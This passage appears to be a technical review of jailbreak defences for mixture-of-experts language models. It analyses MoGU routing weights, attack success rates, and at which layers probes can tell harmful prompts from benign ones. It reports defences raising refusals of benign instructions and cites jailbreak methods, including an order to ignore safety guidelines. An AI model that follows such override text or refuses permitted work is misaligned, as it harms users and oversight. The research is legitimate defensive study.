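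Routing weights and replies also mismatch on benign instructions. In Qwen2 7B, the original MoGU's routers favoured the glad responder on these instructions, but the share of replies containing a refusal phrase rose from 6.1% in the undefended model to 31.0%. Some of these replies may not be refusals, because the list of phrases includes ordinary ones such as "I do not". But the same list was used for the undefended model, so the increase is hard to dismiss. On the larger R1 model, the original MoGU cut accuracy on 500 school mathematics problems from 90.4% to 78.6%, while refusal phrases on Just-Eval stayed rare. Routing weights measured on Just-Eval instructions did not indicate that loss of accuracy.

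The plots also leave out plain harmful requests, where the results vary most. With MoGU, Falcon failed on 0.91% of those from AdvBench, the source of the harmful training requests, but on 17.5% of those from Just-Eval. Dolphin, which its developers had not put through a safety review, failed on 2.73% and 65.5% respectively. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the original MoGU raised the failure rate on Just-Eval's harmful questions from 5% to 62.5%. Weights for these requests would show whether the routers failed to detect them or detected them but the model still failed. They would also let readers compare harmful and benign requests from the same collection, which the plots lack.

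### V2's larger shift and V2's gains

V2 had a lower attack success rate than the original MoGU on nine of the eleven models and fewer refusal phrases on eight. This general improvement is consistent with a larger shift in the weights. However, Du and colleagues also report the larger shift on Llama 2 and Vicuna, the two models where V2's attack success rate was not lower.

On Vicuna, the attack success rate was 2.36% with MoGU and 2.79% with V2, while average harmfulness improved from 1.18 to 1.11. All of that improvement came from AutoDAN, where the score fell from 1.76 to 1.00. On PAIR, harmfulness rose from 1.26 to 1.44 and attack success from 4% to 10%. These differences rest on very few replies. The rise in attack success on PAIR is from two replies to five out of 50, and one reply on any 50-prompt attack changes the average attack success rate by 0.29 percentage points. The tables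 have no error bars, and in the MoGU paper Vicuna's replies were randomly sampled, so a second run could easily reverse the order of the two versions. Vicuna's results aren't evidence that V2 is less safe, but they also show no clear safety gain for the weights to explain.

The two shifts are also hard to compare because the averages cover different layers. The original MoGU's averages include every layer, while V2's include only the later half, where harmful and benign requests were easiest to tell apart. If the original's early routers gave benign instructions an average glad weight of 0.6 and its later routers gave them 0.8, its overall average would be 0.7. V2 would average 0.8 if its routers behaved exactly like the original's later ones. A fair comparison would need to average the same layers in both versions.

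V2 also changed more than the routers. When Du and colleagues left out the training of queries and keys, the average attack success rate rose on all five models they tested:

| Model | Original MoGU | Full V2 | V2 without query and key training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.43% | 0.64% | 0.78% |
| Vicuna | 2.36% | 2.79% | 5.14% |
| Falcon | 10.70% | 6.56% | 9.10% |
| Mistral | 17.65% | 8.29% | 23.68% |
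| Qwen2 | 5.21% | 2.21% | 8.06% |

On every model except Falcon, V2 without this training was worse than the original MoGU, so much of V2's advantage seems to come from the new queries and keys. They may make harmful requests easier for the routers to detect, which would show in the routing weights. But the training also directly rewards refusing harmful requests, so the new queries and keys could make the model refuse more often even if the routing weights stayed the same.

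Another experiment suggests that the routers themselves contribute to the defence. On the same five models, routers in the later half of the layers defended much better than routers in the early half. The probing classifier had also done best in the later half, so the defence worked better where the routers had more information. But later layers are also closer to the output, so a change there may affect the reply more directly.

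The larger shift in routing weights may well be part of the reason for V2's gains, but "fully explain" is too strong because the plots can't separate the shift's effect from that of the changed attention. To separate them, a researcher could keep V2's trained queries and keys and set its routing weights to the original MoGU's values in the layers where both have routers. If most of the gain disappeared, the routing weights would be its main cause.

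### Figures that disagree

The MoGU and MoGU V2 papers differ sharply on how often MoGU makes Vicuna refuse benign instructions. The first reports a refusal-phrase rate of 2.05% with MoGU and 3.63% without a defence. The second reports 22.88% with MoGU and 5.75% without a defence.

The lower figure, 2.05%, is probably a misprint. It would mean 16.4 of the 800 replies were refusals, which is impossible, while 20.50% would be exactly 164. The higher rate would also roughly match the other paper's figure and fit the fall in Vicuna's helpfulness score from 4.19 to 3.86 in the MoGU paper. But Du and colleagues kept 2.05% in the published conference version, and their slides describe the rejection rate as very close to that of the undefended model. If the true rate is 20.5%, that description is wrong for Vicuna, which refused much more often with the original MoGU than they reported.

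The V2 paper's account of its own ablation doesn't match its table either. According to the text, removing the ratio loss from the responders' training did the most damage on Vicuna, while removing the L1 term did the most on Falcon. The table has it the other way round:

| Removed from V2 | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.79% | 6.56% |
| Ratio loss | 5.00% | 16.74% |
| L1 term | 21.78% | 13.05% |

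Du and colleagues may have swapped the two models in either the text or the table, and the MoGU paper doesn't settle which. In the MoGU paper, removing the L1 term did the most damage on both models, which supports the table for Vicuna and the text for Falcon. According to the same text, removing any component weakened the defence, but removing the ratio loss slightly lowered the attack success rate on Llama 2 (from 0.64% to 0.49%) and Mistral (from 8.29% to 7.71%). The importance of the L1 term for Vicuna is fairly secure, since the tables in both papers show it, but the ranking of components on Falcon is uncertain.

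### Replications and later routers

Independent replications of MoGU's weight plots or defence results are hard to find. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares how often eleven defences make models refuse safe prompts, but it doesn't include MoGU. In that comparison, the refusal rate depended on the combination of defence and model. The original MoGU's results fit this pattern, with the share of replies to benign prompts that contain a refusal phrase ranging from 1.8% on R1-Qwen 1.5B to 31.0% on Qwen2 7B.

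Other researchers have since built related routers that are trained differently or choose differently. *Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) describes a router that switches between two paths at each layer, based on an estimate of how likely the request is to call for a refusal. If the estimate is below a threshold, the ordinary feed-forward block processes the request. Otherwise, a modified block suppresses harmful content. A record of this router would show which path it chose at each layer, rather than intermediate weights like MoGU's. Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *MidPO*, also use a mixture of experts to balance safety and helpfulness, and train it on preferences between replies.

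SafeMoE, the method in *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), departs further from MoGU. Its experts are low-rank changes trained on unsafe data, and a router in every layer picks a few of them for each token so that their combined output gives a safe, informative reply. The router is trained on safe replies using cross-entropy. Since all the experts come from unsafe data, none corresponds to MoGU's unwilling responder, and a high weight on one expert does not clearly indicate refusal.

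The best outside evidence on whether such training carries over to jailbreaks comes from a test in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). The paper uses a gate, a detector that decides when to push a model's hidden states in a direction associated with refusal. Both the detector and the direction came from AdvBench, while the test requests came from another collection, HarmBench, and used prefix injection, a jailbreak that dictates how the reply should begin. On 200 prompts, the gate cut the attack success rate from 93.5% to 5.5% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 9.6%). On Falcon-Mamba, it produced no false alarms on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Exam questions are easy to tell from harmful requests, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. Still, unlike MoGU's average weights, this test directly counts the gate's mistakes on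 benign prompts.

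## How expert selection differs between benign and harmful prompts

Expert routers, which developers train without safety labels, send benign and harmful prompts mostly to the same experts. Researchers found clear differences at a minority of experts, more so in some models than in others. In Mixtral, Siddiky classed 216 of the 256 layer–expert pairs as shared, 22 as leaning benign and 18 as leaning harmful. Some or even most of those 40 differences could be due to chance, because the study used only 20 prompts and didn't estimate how large a difference chance would produce.

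### How researchers measure expert selection

The simplest measure is selection frequency, an expert's share of all the selections in its layer. Siddiky computes it for each prompt and then averages over the prompts in each group. Mixtral selects two different experts for each token, so an expert's frequency is 12.5% if the router uses all eight equally, and it can't exceed 50%. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of inputs instead of selections, which doubles every figure for Mixtral. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) counts only the expert that the router ranks first for each token.

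An expert's benign-harmful gap is its selection frequency on harmful prompts minus its selection frequency on benign ones. A gap of 5 percentage points on Siddiky's scale would be 10 points on Liang and colleagues' scale, so gaps from different papers aren't directly comparable. On Siddiky's scale, the frequencies in a layer add up to 100% for both harmful and benign prompts, so the gaps in a layer add up to zero. If the router selects one expert more often on harmful prompts, it must select others less often.

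Entropy summarises how evenly the router spreads its selections within a layer. For frequencies p₁ to p_N,

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N)

effective number of experts = e^entropy.

The effective number of experts is 8 if the router uses eight experts equally and 1 if it uses only one. It is easier to interpret than entropy, but neither measure shows which experts the router uses most. Two groups of prompts could have the same entropy even if the router sends them to entirely different experts.

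A divergence does take the identity of the experts into account. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average:

divergence = entropy of the average distribution − average of the two entropies.

Dividing the result by ln 2 puts it on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no expert in common. A hypothetical layer with four experts shows how the measures differ:

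| Prompts | A | B | C | D | Entropy | Effective experts | Divergence from benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.28 | 3.60 | 0 |
| Harmful, small shift | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 1.37 | 3.92 | 0.017 |
| Harmful, order reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 1.28 | 3.60 | 0.154 |

In the last row, expert A has a gap of −30 points and expert D a gap of +30 points, but the effective number is the same as for benign prompts.

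Gradient-based importance measures how sensitive the model's loss is to the router. Siddiky runs a prompt through the model, computes the loss over the sequence, and takes its gradient with respect to the router's matrix. In Mixtral, 4,096 numbers in that matrix produce each expert's score. The expert's importance is the average size of the gradient over those numbers, ignoring its sign:

importance = average of |change in loss ÷ small change in the number|.

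If raising one number by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.000004, its gradient is 0.004.

High importance doesn't mean that an expert contributes much to the output. Suppose Mixtral selects two experts with outputs A and B and gives them weights w and 1 − w. The layer adds wA + (1 − w)B to the hidden state, and a small change in the first expert's score changes this sum in proportion to

w(1 − w)(A − B).

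As in MoGU's routers, the factor w(1 − w) shrinks as w nears 0 or 1, so the gradient is small where the router gives one expert nearly all the weight, even if that expert has a large effect on the output. The gradient is also small where the two experts produce similar outputs. It depends on the choice of loss too, because the router's effect on how well the model predicts a sequence is different from its effect on whether the model refuses.

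### Mixtral on 10 benign and 10 harmful prompts

Siddiky ran 10 prompts of each kind through the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B. The two groups used the experts about equally evenly:

| Selection frequency | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Largest frequency in a layer, average of 32 layers | 24.4% | 23.7% |
| Two largest frequencies together, average of 32 layers | 43.3% | 42.4% |
| Effective experts out of 8, average of 32 layers | 6.74 | 6.87 |
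| Effective experts out of 8, average of layers 24–31 | 6.80 | 7.09 |
| Pairs needed to cover 80% of selections, single prompts | 151.1 | 154.3 |
| Pairs needed to cover 80% of selections, group average | 176 | 174 |

The last two rows show how many of the 256 layer–expert pairs, starting with the most frequently selected, are needed to cover 80% of all selections. Harmful prompts needed more pairs than benign ones when measured individually, so their selections were more spread out, but they needed fewer in the group averages. The direction of the difference depends on how Siddiky summarised the data, which suggests that neither group is reliably more concentrated.

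Short texts also make selection look more concentrated than it is, just as six rolls of a fair die rarely show all six faces. This is probably one reason single prompts needed about 150 pairs, while the group averages needed about 175. Perfectly even use would require 205. Siddiky doesn't give prompt lengths, and if the benign prompts were shorter, that could account for some of the difference between 6.74 and 6.87 effective experts.

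Expert selection was most concentrated around layers 8 to 15, counting from 0. The most-selected expert in a layer could differ from prompt to prompt, but its selection frequency, averaged over prompts, peaked at 29.8% for benign prompts (at layer 15) and 30.3% for harmful ones (at layer 8). Even in these layers, the effective number of experts never fell below 6.03, so the router favoured one or two experts while still using the rest. The two groups differed most clearly in the last eight layers, where selections were more spread out on harmful prompts.

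Gradient-based importance has a very different profile. The highest value in each layer stayed small through most of the model and then rose steeply. It went from 0.00005 at layer 0 to 0.0048 at layer 31 on benign prompts, and from 0.00003 to 0.0037 on harmful prompts. Importance was also less evenly shared within layers. Siddiky applied the same formula to the importance scores and found that the effective number of experts was about 4.5 to 5.9 through most of the model, but fell to 2.89 for benign prompts and 3.22 for harmful prompts at the end.

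This profile is weak evidence that the last layers do more to distinguish harmful prompts, because both groups have it, largely at the same experts. Eight of the ten pairs with the highest importance are the same in both groups, and all eight are in layers 28 to 31. The two groups share only three of their ten most frequently selected pairs.

To find experts that lean towards one group, Siddiky classed a pair as leaning harmful if its gap was at least 5 percentage points and its average frequency on harmful prompts was high enough, with a minimum of about 8%. The rule for benign-leaning pairs was the mirror image. A similar rule for gradients used a threshold of 0.0001 for both the gap and the average:

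| Measure | Shared | Leaning benign | Leaning harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection frequency | 216 | 22 | 18 |
| Gradient-based importance | 245 | 6 | 5 |

The gaps in each layer have to add up to zero, so the near balance between the 22 and the 18 is not surprising. In layer 12, for example, expert 1 is one of the strongest benign-leaning experts and expert 2 is one of the strongest harmful-leaning ones.

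The two measures pick out different experts. Siddiky names eight pairs with the strongest leanings by frequency and ten by gradient, and no pair is on both lists. The frequency list runs from layer 3 to layer 27, and the gradient list from layer 18 to layer 29. The gradient list starts later partly because of its threshold. At layer 0, the highest importance was only about half the threshold, so no expert there could have had a large enough gap.

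### What chance alone would produce

Siddiky looked at the gaps and averages and picked thresholds that left a small set of clearly separated experts. Siddiky calls this rule a heuristic filter. But thresholds chosen this way would leave a small set of experts in almost any data, including data from two groups of benign prompts. The counts of 22 and 18 therefore need a chance baseline, which the study doesn't provide.

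A permutation test would supply one. If the labels "benign" and "harmful" have nothing to do with routing, then swapping them among the prompts should make no difference beyond chance. The researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Compute the 256 frequencies for each of the 20 prompts, and fix the threshold.
2. Count the pairs whose gap reaches the threshold under the true labels. In Siddiky's data, this count is 40.
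3. Label ten prompts at random as harmful and the other ten as benign, and count again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, for example 10,000. (There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 prompts into two groups of ten.)
5. Add one to the number of shuffles that gave at least 40 pairs, and divide by 10,001.

The result is a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if the labels don't matter. The researcher must shuffle the labels of whole prompts, not individual tokens, because tokens from the same prompt share a topic and are not independent. If the researcher has already looked at the data to choose the threshold, a statistic that needs no threshold, such as the sum of the absolute gaps, is safer.

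A gap between an expert's average selection rates on benign and harmful prompts can arise by chance, especially in a small sample. Suppose the router selects one expert 8%, 10% and 12% of the time on three benign prompts, and 11%, 15% and 16% of the time on three harmful ones. The averages are 10% and 14%, a gap of 4 points. There are 20 ways to divide the six prompts into two labelled groups of three, and four of them, including the true one, give a gap of at least 4 points in either direction. The p-value is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, so a gap at least this large would arise by chance one time in five, even though the two groups barely overlap.

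In Siddiky's study, the number of the 256 pairs that would show a 5-point gap by chance depends on how much an expert's frequency varies from prompt to prompt. With ten prompts per group, the gap between two averages has a standard deviation about 0.45 times that of a single prompt. If the frequencies vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, a normal approximation predicts that 6 or 7 pairs will reach the threshold by chance. If the standard deviation is 8 points, it predicts about 41, as many as Siddiky found.

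Siddiky doesn't report this variation, but other figures in the paper suggest it was considerable. The highest frequency among all 256 pairs averaged 36.7% on single benign prompts. When each pair's frequency was first averaged over the ten prompts, the highest was 27.6%, so the most-used expert often changed from one prompt to the next. Part of the 40 is probably due to chance, and the published figures don't rule out that most of it is.

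The test can also identify individual experts. Testing each of the 256 pairs separately at the usual 5% level would produce about 13 false findings. To avoid this, the researcher can record the largest gap among all 256 pairs in every shuffle and accept only those true gaps that exceed 95% of these maxima. With 20 prompts, few experts might pass, but those that did would be far better candidates for an experiment than the largest observed gaps. (Siddiky did test whether suppressing some of the benign-leaning experts changes refusals.)

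Liang and colleagues studied OLMoE, which has 16 layers of 64 experts. They compared harmful requests that the model refused with jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answered, and in each batch they selected the 128 experts with the largest gaps between the two sets. Between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in layers 0 to 3, and none came after layer 5. But the gaps were about equally large in all 16 layers when averaged over time. The early layers supplied most of the extreme values because their routing varied more from batch to batch. A researcher with only one batch might have wrongly concluded that the early layers respond most to jailbreaks.

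The choice of baseline also matters. Liang and colleagues report that the experts selected for different jailbreak methods overlapped about five times as much as random selection would predict, and take this as a sign that the methods share underlying experts. They measure overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets of 128 from all 1,024 experts would share about 16, for an overlap of 16 ÷ 240 = 0.07. If both sets were drawn at random from the 256 experts in layers 0 to 3, they would share about 64, for an overlap of 64 ÷ 192 = 0.33, five times as much. Allowing for the 4% to 14% of selections outside those layers lowers this to about four times. Most of the reported overlap could therefore come from the noisy early layers, even if no particular expert responds to several kinds of jailbreak.

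### gpt-oss, OLMoE and Mixtral compared

Marbut and colleagues used a much larger sample of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, which Arditi and colleagues had compiled to study refusal in ordinary models. Other things being equal, using 20 times as many prompts makes differences due to chance about 4.5 times smaller. Marbut and colleagues recorded only the top-ranked expert in each layer, and only for the last five tokens of each prompt, so each frequency is based on 1,000 tokens per group.

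In gpt-oss-20b, most experts ranked first about equally often on benign and harmful prompts, while a small number had large gaps. OLMoE was similar. In Mixtral, the gaps were spread over more experts, and few stood out. The appendix gives an entropy for each model, measured without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and with each of two safety prompts. The ranges below cover all three settings.

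| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Parameters per expert | Entropy, top-ranked expert only | Entropy, all selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 24.9 million | 1.42–1.55 | 1.96–2.20 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6.3 million | 1.66–2.40 | 2.80–3.15 |
| Mixtral | 8 | 2 | 176 million | 3.17–3.30 | 3.15–3.28 |

These entropies are hard to interpret exactly because the table's caption describes them as entropies of the gaps, the text describes them as entropies of the routing frequencies, and the paper gives neither a formula nor a unit. They can't be the per-layer entropy defined above, because all of Mixtral's values exceed the maximum for eight experts, which is 2.08 with natural logarithms and 3 with base-2 logarithms. They might measure how the total gap is divided among all the experts in the model, or how varied the sizes of the gaps are. The ranking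 of the three models agrees with the paper's maps of the gaps, but the values can't be converted into a number of experts.

Marbut and colleagues suggest that because Mixtral has only a few large experts, each one had to handle varied material. This is plausible because, if all experts are used evenly, each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, compared with an eighth in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. An expert that processes that much text can't be reserved for anything as rare as dangerous requests. Having more combinations of experts also lets a router distinguish more finely between kinds of text. Mixtral's router can choose only 28 pairs of experts in a layer, whereas gpt-oss-20b's can choose 35,960 sets of four and OLMoE's more than 4 billion sets of eight.

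The number and size of experts can't be the whole explanation, though. OLMoE has twice as many experts per layer as gpt-oss-20b, and each is about a quarter of the size, but gpt-oss-20b has the lower entropy. The three models also differ in their training data, load balancing and refusal training, and Mixtral's experts may have started as copies of one another. Three models are too few to separate these causes.

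Part of the contrast also comes from counting only the top-ranked expert. Suppose an expert scores slightly below another on benign prompts and slightly above it on harmful ones. If the router selects both every time, the share of cases where the first expert ranks top rises from 0% to 100%, even though it is selected just as often and the weights barely change. When Marbut and colleagues counted all selected experts, the average entropy rose by 38% in gpt-oss-20b and by about 44% in OLMoE, while Mixtral's hardly changed. The gaps in the first two models are therefore less concentrated than the top-ranked counts suggest, and OLMoE's entropy comes close to Mixtral's.

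Marbut and colleagues give a further reason to distrust the top-ranked counts. They report that the four selected experts in gpt-oss-20b hold only 15% of the total routing probability, while a uniform distribution would give any four experts 12.5%. This would mean the router assigns the selected experts only slightly more probability than the others. But the 15% might be an artefact of applying softmax twice. The model's own softmax already gives the four selected experts weights that add up to 1, and the other 28 have a weight of 0. Applying softmax again to these 32 weights would give the selected experts between 15.5% and 17% of the total, whatever their original weights were.

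Results from Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the router probabilities in gpt-oss-20b are less flat than Marbut and colleagues report. Zhang's team compared the probabilities while the model processed refusals of different harmful requests, and found an average divergence of 0.25. If the probabilities were as flat as reported, the divergence would be well below 0.01. The rise in entropy is better evidence against relying on top-ranked counts.

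The choice of the last five tokens also affects how to interpret the gaps. In the chat format that Marbut and colleagues used for gpt-oss-20b, six fixed tokens follow the user's request. If they took the last five tokens from the formatted prompt, those tokens were the same for every request, and the gaps must come from information that attention carried over from earlier tokens. Siddiky counted selections across each whole prompt, so the two Mixtral results describe different things, even though the gaps were diffuse in both.

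### Other recent models

In *SAFEx* (2025), researchers at Shenzhen University and ByteDance compared plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of those requests, and benign requests in Mixtral, deepseek-moe-16b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The pattern of frequently selected experts was similar for benign and plain harmful requests, but jailbreaks changed which experts were selected most often. The benign requests came from two moderation datasets that also supplied some of the harmful ones, so the two groups probably differed less in style than groups from unrelated collections would.

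*SAFEx* includes tokens from the model's replies when calculating how often the router selects each expert. A successful jailbreak produces a long compliant answer, while the plain request might produce a short refusal, and this difference alone could change which experts are selected most. The similarity between benign and plain harmful requests is more surprising, because their replies should also differ.

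To make its lists of experts more reliable, *SAFEx* also drew repeated samples from each group of prompts and kept only the experts that ranked near the top in every sample. This removes experts whose rank depends on a few unusual prompts, but it doesn't measure how much the groups would differ by chance. An expert that the router favours on all kinds of text would pass for every group. *SAFEx* then labelled the experts common to the plain harmful and jailbreak lists as identifying harmful content, without excluding those also on the benign list. Since the benign and plain harmful patterns were similar, the router may favour some of these experts whether or not a prompt is harmful.

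Zhang and colleagues compared routing on harmful requests with routing on coding and translation requests, and they also rewrote some harmful requests as benign ones with a similar topic and structure. One pair asks for step-by-step instructions to steal someone's identity and to get a legal identity. The paper gives these average divergences, without naming the model or the number of rewritten pairs:

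| Comparison | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Harmful and translation requests | 0.707 |
| Harmful and coding requests | 0.522 |
| Translation and coding requests | 0.415 |
| Two unrelated harmful requests | 0.236 |
| Two unrelated benign rewrites | 0.228 |
| A harmful request and its benign rewrite | 0.101 |

The large differences in the first two rows don't by themselves show that routing strongly separates harmful from benign requests, because they lack a baseline. The last three rows provide one. Two unrelated harmful requests differ more than twice as much as a harmful request and its rewrite. The figure for rewrites is low partly because Zhang and colleagues compare the two texts token by token, and the routing is identical up to the first word that differs. Even so, the size of the benign-harmful difference clearly depends on which benign prompts the researcher chooses.

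It depends on the measure as well. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the eight most heavily weighted experts in each layer two texts have in common. They did this for refusals of different harmful requests in three models:

| Model | Experts in common out of 8 | Expected for random sets of 8 | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.34 | 2.0 | 0.247 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.71 | 0.5 | 0.349 |
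| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.79 | 1.0 | 0.031 |

Qwen3 has the most experts in common but also the highest divergence. Both can be true because the count of common experts pools all the tokens of a text, while the divergence compares individual tokens. Two texts can use the same experts overall but at different positions. Pooled frequencies like Siddiky's don't capture these differences in order.

The largest model in these comparisons is Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues, who studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral, say that limited computing power kept them from testing models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. Marbut and colleagues cite work by Dahlke and colleagues on DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model built on V3, among studies in which routers selected some experts more often on harmful prompts. A brief search found no studies comparing routing on benign and harmful prompts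 in Llama 4, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. It also found none for Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, Nemotron-3 or DeepSeek V4, but the search terms didn't include those names.

Results from Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b may not carry over to these families, because most of them also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. A shared expert's selection frequency is 100% on both benign and harmful prompts, so the gap is always zero, even if the expert responds very differently to the two. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) looked for safety-related neurons (individual units inside an expert) in four models with shared experts. These neurons were 0.63 to 0.89 times as dense in the shared experts as in the routed ones. A comparison of routing in Llama 4 or Kimi K2 would miss whatever part the shared experts play in handling harmful requests.

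## At which layers and tokens the separation appears

MoGU V2 has routers only in the later half of the layers, because Du and colleagues found benign and malicious instructions easiest to tell apart there. Other studies of hidden states find a clear difference in the first few layers, or one that peaks in the middle layers and then weakens on jailbreaks. Much of this disagreement seems to come from differences in method. Fewer studies look at individual tokens, but the design of these models means that two prompts can't produce different router weights before the first token on which they differ.

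### The probe behind MoGU V2

Du and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer, using the hidden state of each instruction's final token at that layer. They trained on 100 pairs of instructions, each with one benign and one malicious member, and tested on another 100 pairs. Test performance rose with depth in mainstream, small and reasoning models, and it stayed high throughout the second half of the layers.

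The classifier has no nonlinear step before its sigmoid, so it reduces to a linear probe, just as the router formula does. But the probe takes the hidden state as input, which contains contributions from every earlier layer, while a router takes only the mixture of values that its own layer's attention has gathered. The probe could therefore score well at a layer whose router receives little information for telling benign inputs from harmful ones.

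The test set also has only 200 instructions, so an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A steady rise in accuracy over many layers is unlikely to be noise, but a difference between two neighbouring layers could be.

Routers in the later half also defended much better than routers in the early half. This could be because they received better information or because they had more effect on the reply. In a 32-layer model, at least 16 later layers process whatever an early-half router changes, and they may undo it. A researcher could separate the two explanations by running each prompt twice, recording the late routers' weights on the first run and applying them to the early layers on the second. If the early layers then defended well, their own routers had probably lacked information.

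### Studies that find the signal in the first layers

In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that simple classifiers could separate malicious from normal requests in the early layers, using the last token in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. It approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within the next few. Base models, which had no refusal training, gave about the same results as chat models.

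They also trained classifiers to sort prompts three ways, into normal requests, malicious requests and jailbreaks. One classifier was a linear support vector machine (SVM), and the other was a small neural network with 100 hidden units (MLP). These are some of the accuracies, in percent, with layers counted from 0:

| Model | Classifier | Embeddings | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
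| Llama 2 7B | SVM | 31.3 | 85.3 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | MLP | 32.9 | 97.1 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | SVM | 31.3 | 72.2 | 82.2 | 97.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | MLP | 32.9 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | SVM | 31.3 | 39.1 | 88.4 | 99.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | MLP | 32.9 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Falcon 7B | SVM | 31.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 98.7 |

The prompts for this table were in chat format, which ends every prompt with the same token. The last token's embedding is therefore identical for all prompts, and no classifier could beat chance on it. Zhou and colleagues take the chance-level results on embeddings as proof that their classifiers don't overfit, but the identical embeddings are a simpler explanation for the results in this table.

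The jump at layer 0 is more informative. Attention has run only once by then, so the last token has received little more than a weighted mixture of the prompt's words. Vocabulary alone could probably separate most of these prompts, especially since GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones while the malicious ones came from published test sets. If the two members of each pair in the V2 probe share most of their wording, the task there is harder because the model has to combine words before harm becomes detectable. The early success in one study would then be compatible with the gradual rise in the other.

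Later work also finds signals in early layers. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports that probes on early layers and on final layers both reach an AUROC of about 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Liu, He and colleagues trained a small neural network on the last token at every layer in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). In Qwen3-4B, detection was minimal on the embeddings, strong after one layer, and nearly perfect in the deeper layers. The harmful training prompts were 1,000 texts generated from explicit web images, and the benign ones were 1,000 descriptions of home scenes. The probes therefore learned to detect sexual content, which may appear at a different depth from, say, a request for help with fraud.

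### Do jailbreaks peak in the middle?

Liu and colleagues then tested their probes on harmful prompts with added text. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, when the text came before the prompt, detection stayed high in the early layers but fell sharply in the deeper ones. When the text came after the prompt, detection fell mainly in the middle layers. No single layer detected every variant, so their final detector combined several layers.

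Hoffend (2025), a student, posted a related result for Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. At each layer, Hoffend measured how much farther a base prompt was from a harmful variant than from a harmless paraphrase. For ordinary harmful requests, this difference peaked around layers 75–77 and fell by only 6–13% before the output. For 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

Hoffend notes that unusual formatting could produce the same curve as jailbreak detection, and the experiment had no benign prompts in jailbreak format to rule this out. In the published example, the base prompt is "How do I break into a car?", and the jailbreak variant is the same question after an order to ignore safety guidelines. For such a pair, a late fall in the curve shows only that the model's hidden states for two versions of one request become more alike again, not that later layers override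 a detected jailbreak.

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, also report a signal that is strongest in the intermediate layers and weaker in the last layer. They converted hidden states at eight depths into next-token predictions and measured how uncertain each prediction was. They describe their harmful prompts as jailbreaks, but the prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which are mainly collections of harmful requests. The study is therefore better evidence about harmful requests in general than about rewording.

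Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. For each layer, they computed the direction that best separates harmful from safe prompts and measured how closely the last token's hidden state aligned with it. On harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, alignment started near zero and rose steadily to the last layers. On benign prompts, it stayed flat or fluctuated. Even within this study, the depth at which the rise began depended on the kind of harm. It began around layer 7 for jailbreaks and around layer 19 for social stereotypes.

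### Why studies of the same model disagree

Differences between models can't explain all of this, because four of the studies include some version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. One of them, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), places its probes about two thirds of the way through the model, where it describes the distinction as most linearly accessible.

| Study | Measure | Where the signal is strongest |
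|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Alignment of the last token with a harm direction | Last layers |
| *Prompted to Discriminate* | Linear probe on the last token | About two thirds of the depth |
| Nikolenko and colleagues | Trend in uncertainty across the prompt's tokens | Intermediate layers |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of altered harmful prompts that a probe labels harmful | Early layers, if the added text comes first |

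These measures can disagree even when they describe the same hidden states. Suppose that early in the model, harmful prompts have an average alignment of 0.03 and benign prompts 0.00, both with a standard deviation of 0.005. A threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify almost no prompts. If the averages late in the model are 0.40 and 0.00, both with a standard deviation of 0.15, the harmful prompts' average alignment has grown more than tenfold, but the best threshold would misclassify about 9% of prompts. A rising curve like the one Mohammad and Bayazıt found is therefore compatible with near-perfect classification in the first few layers.

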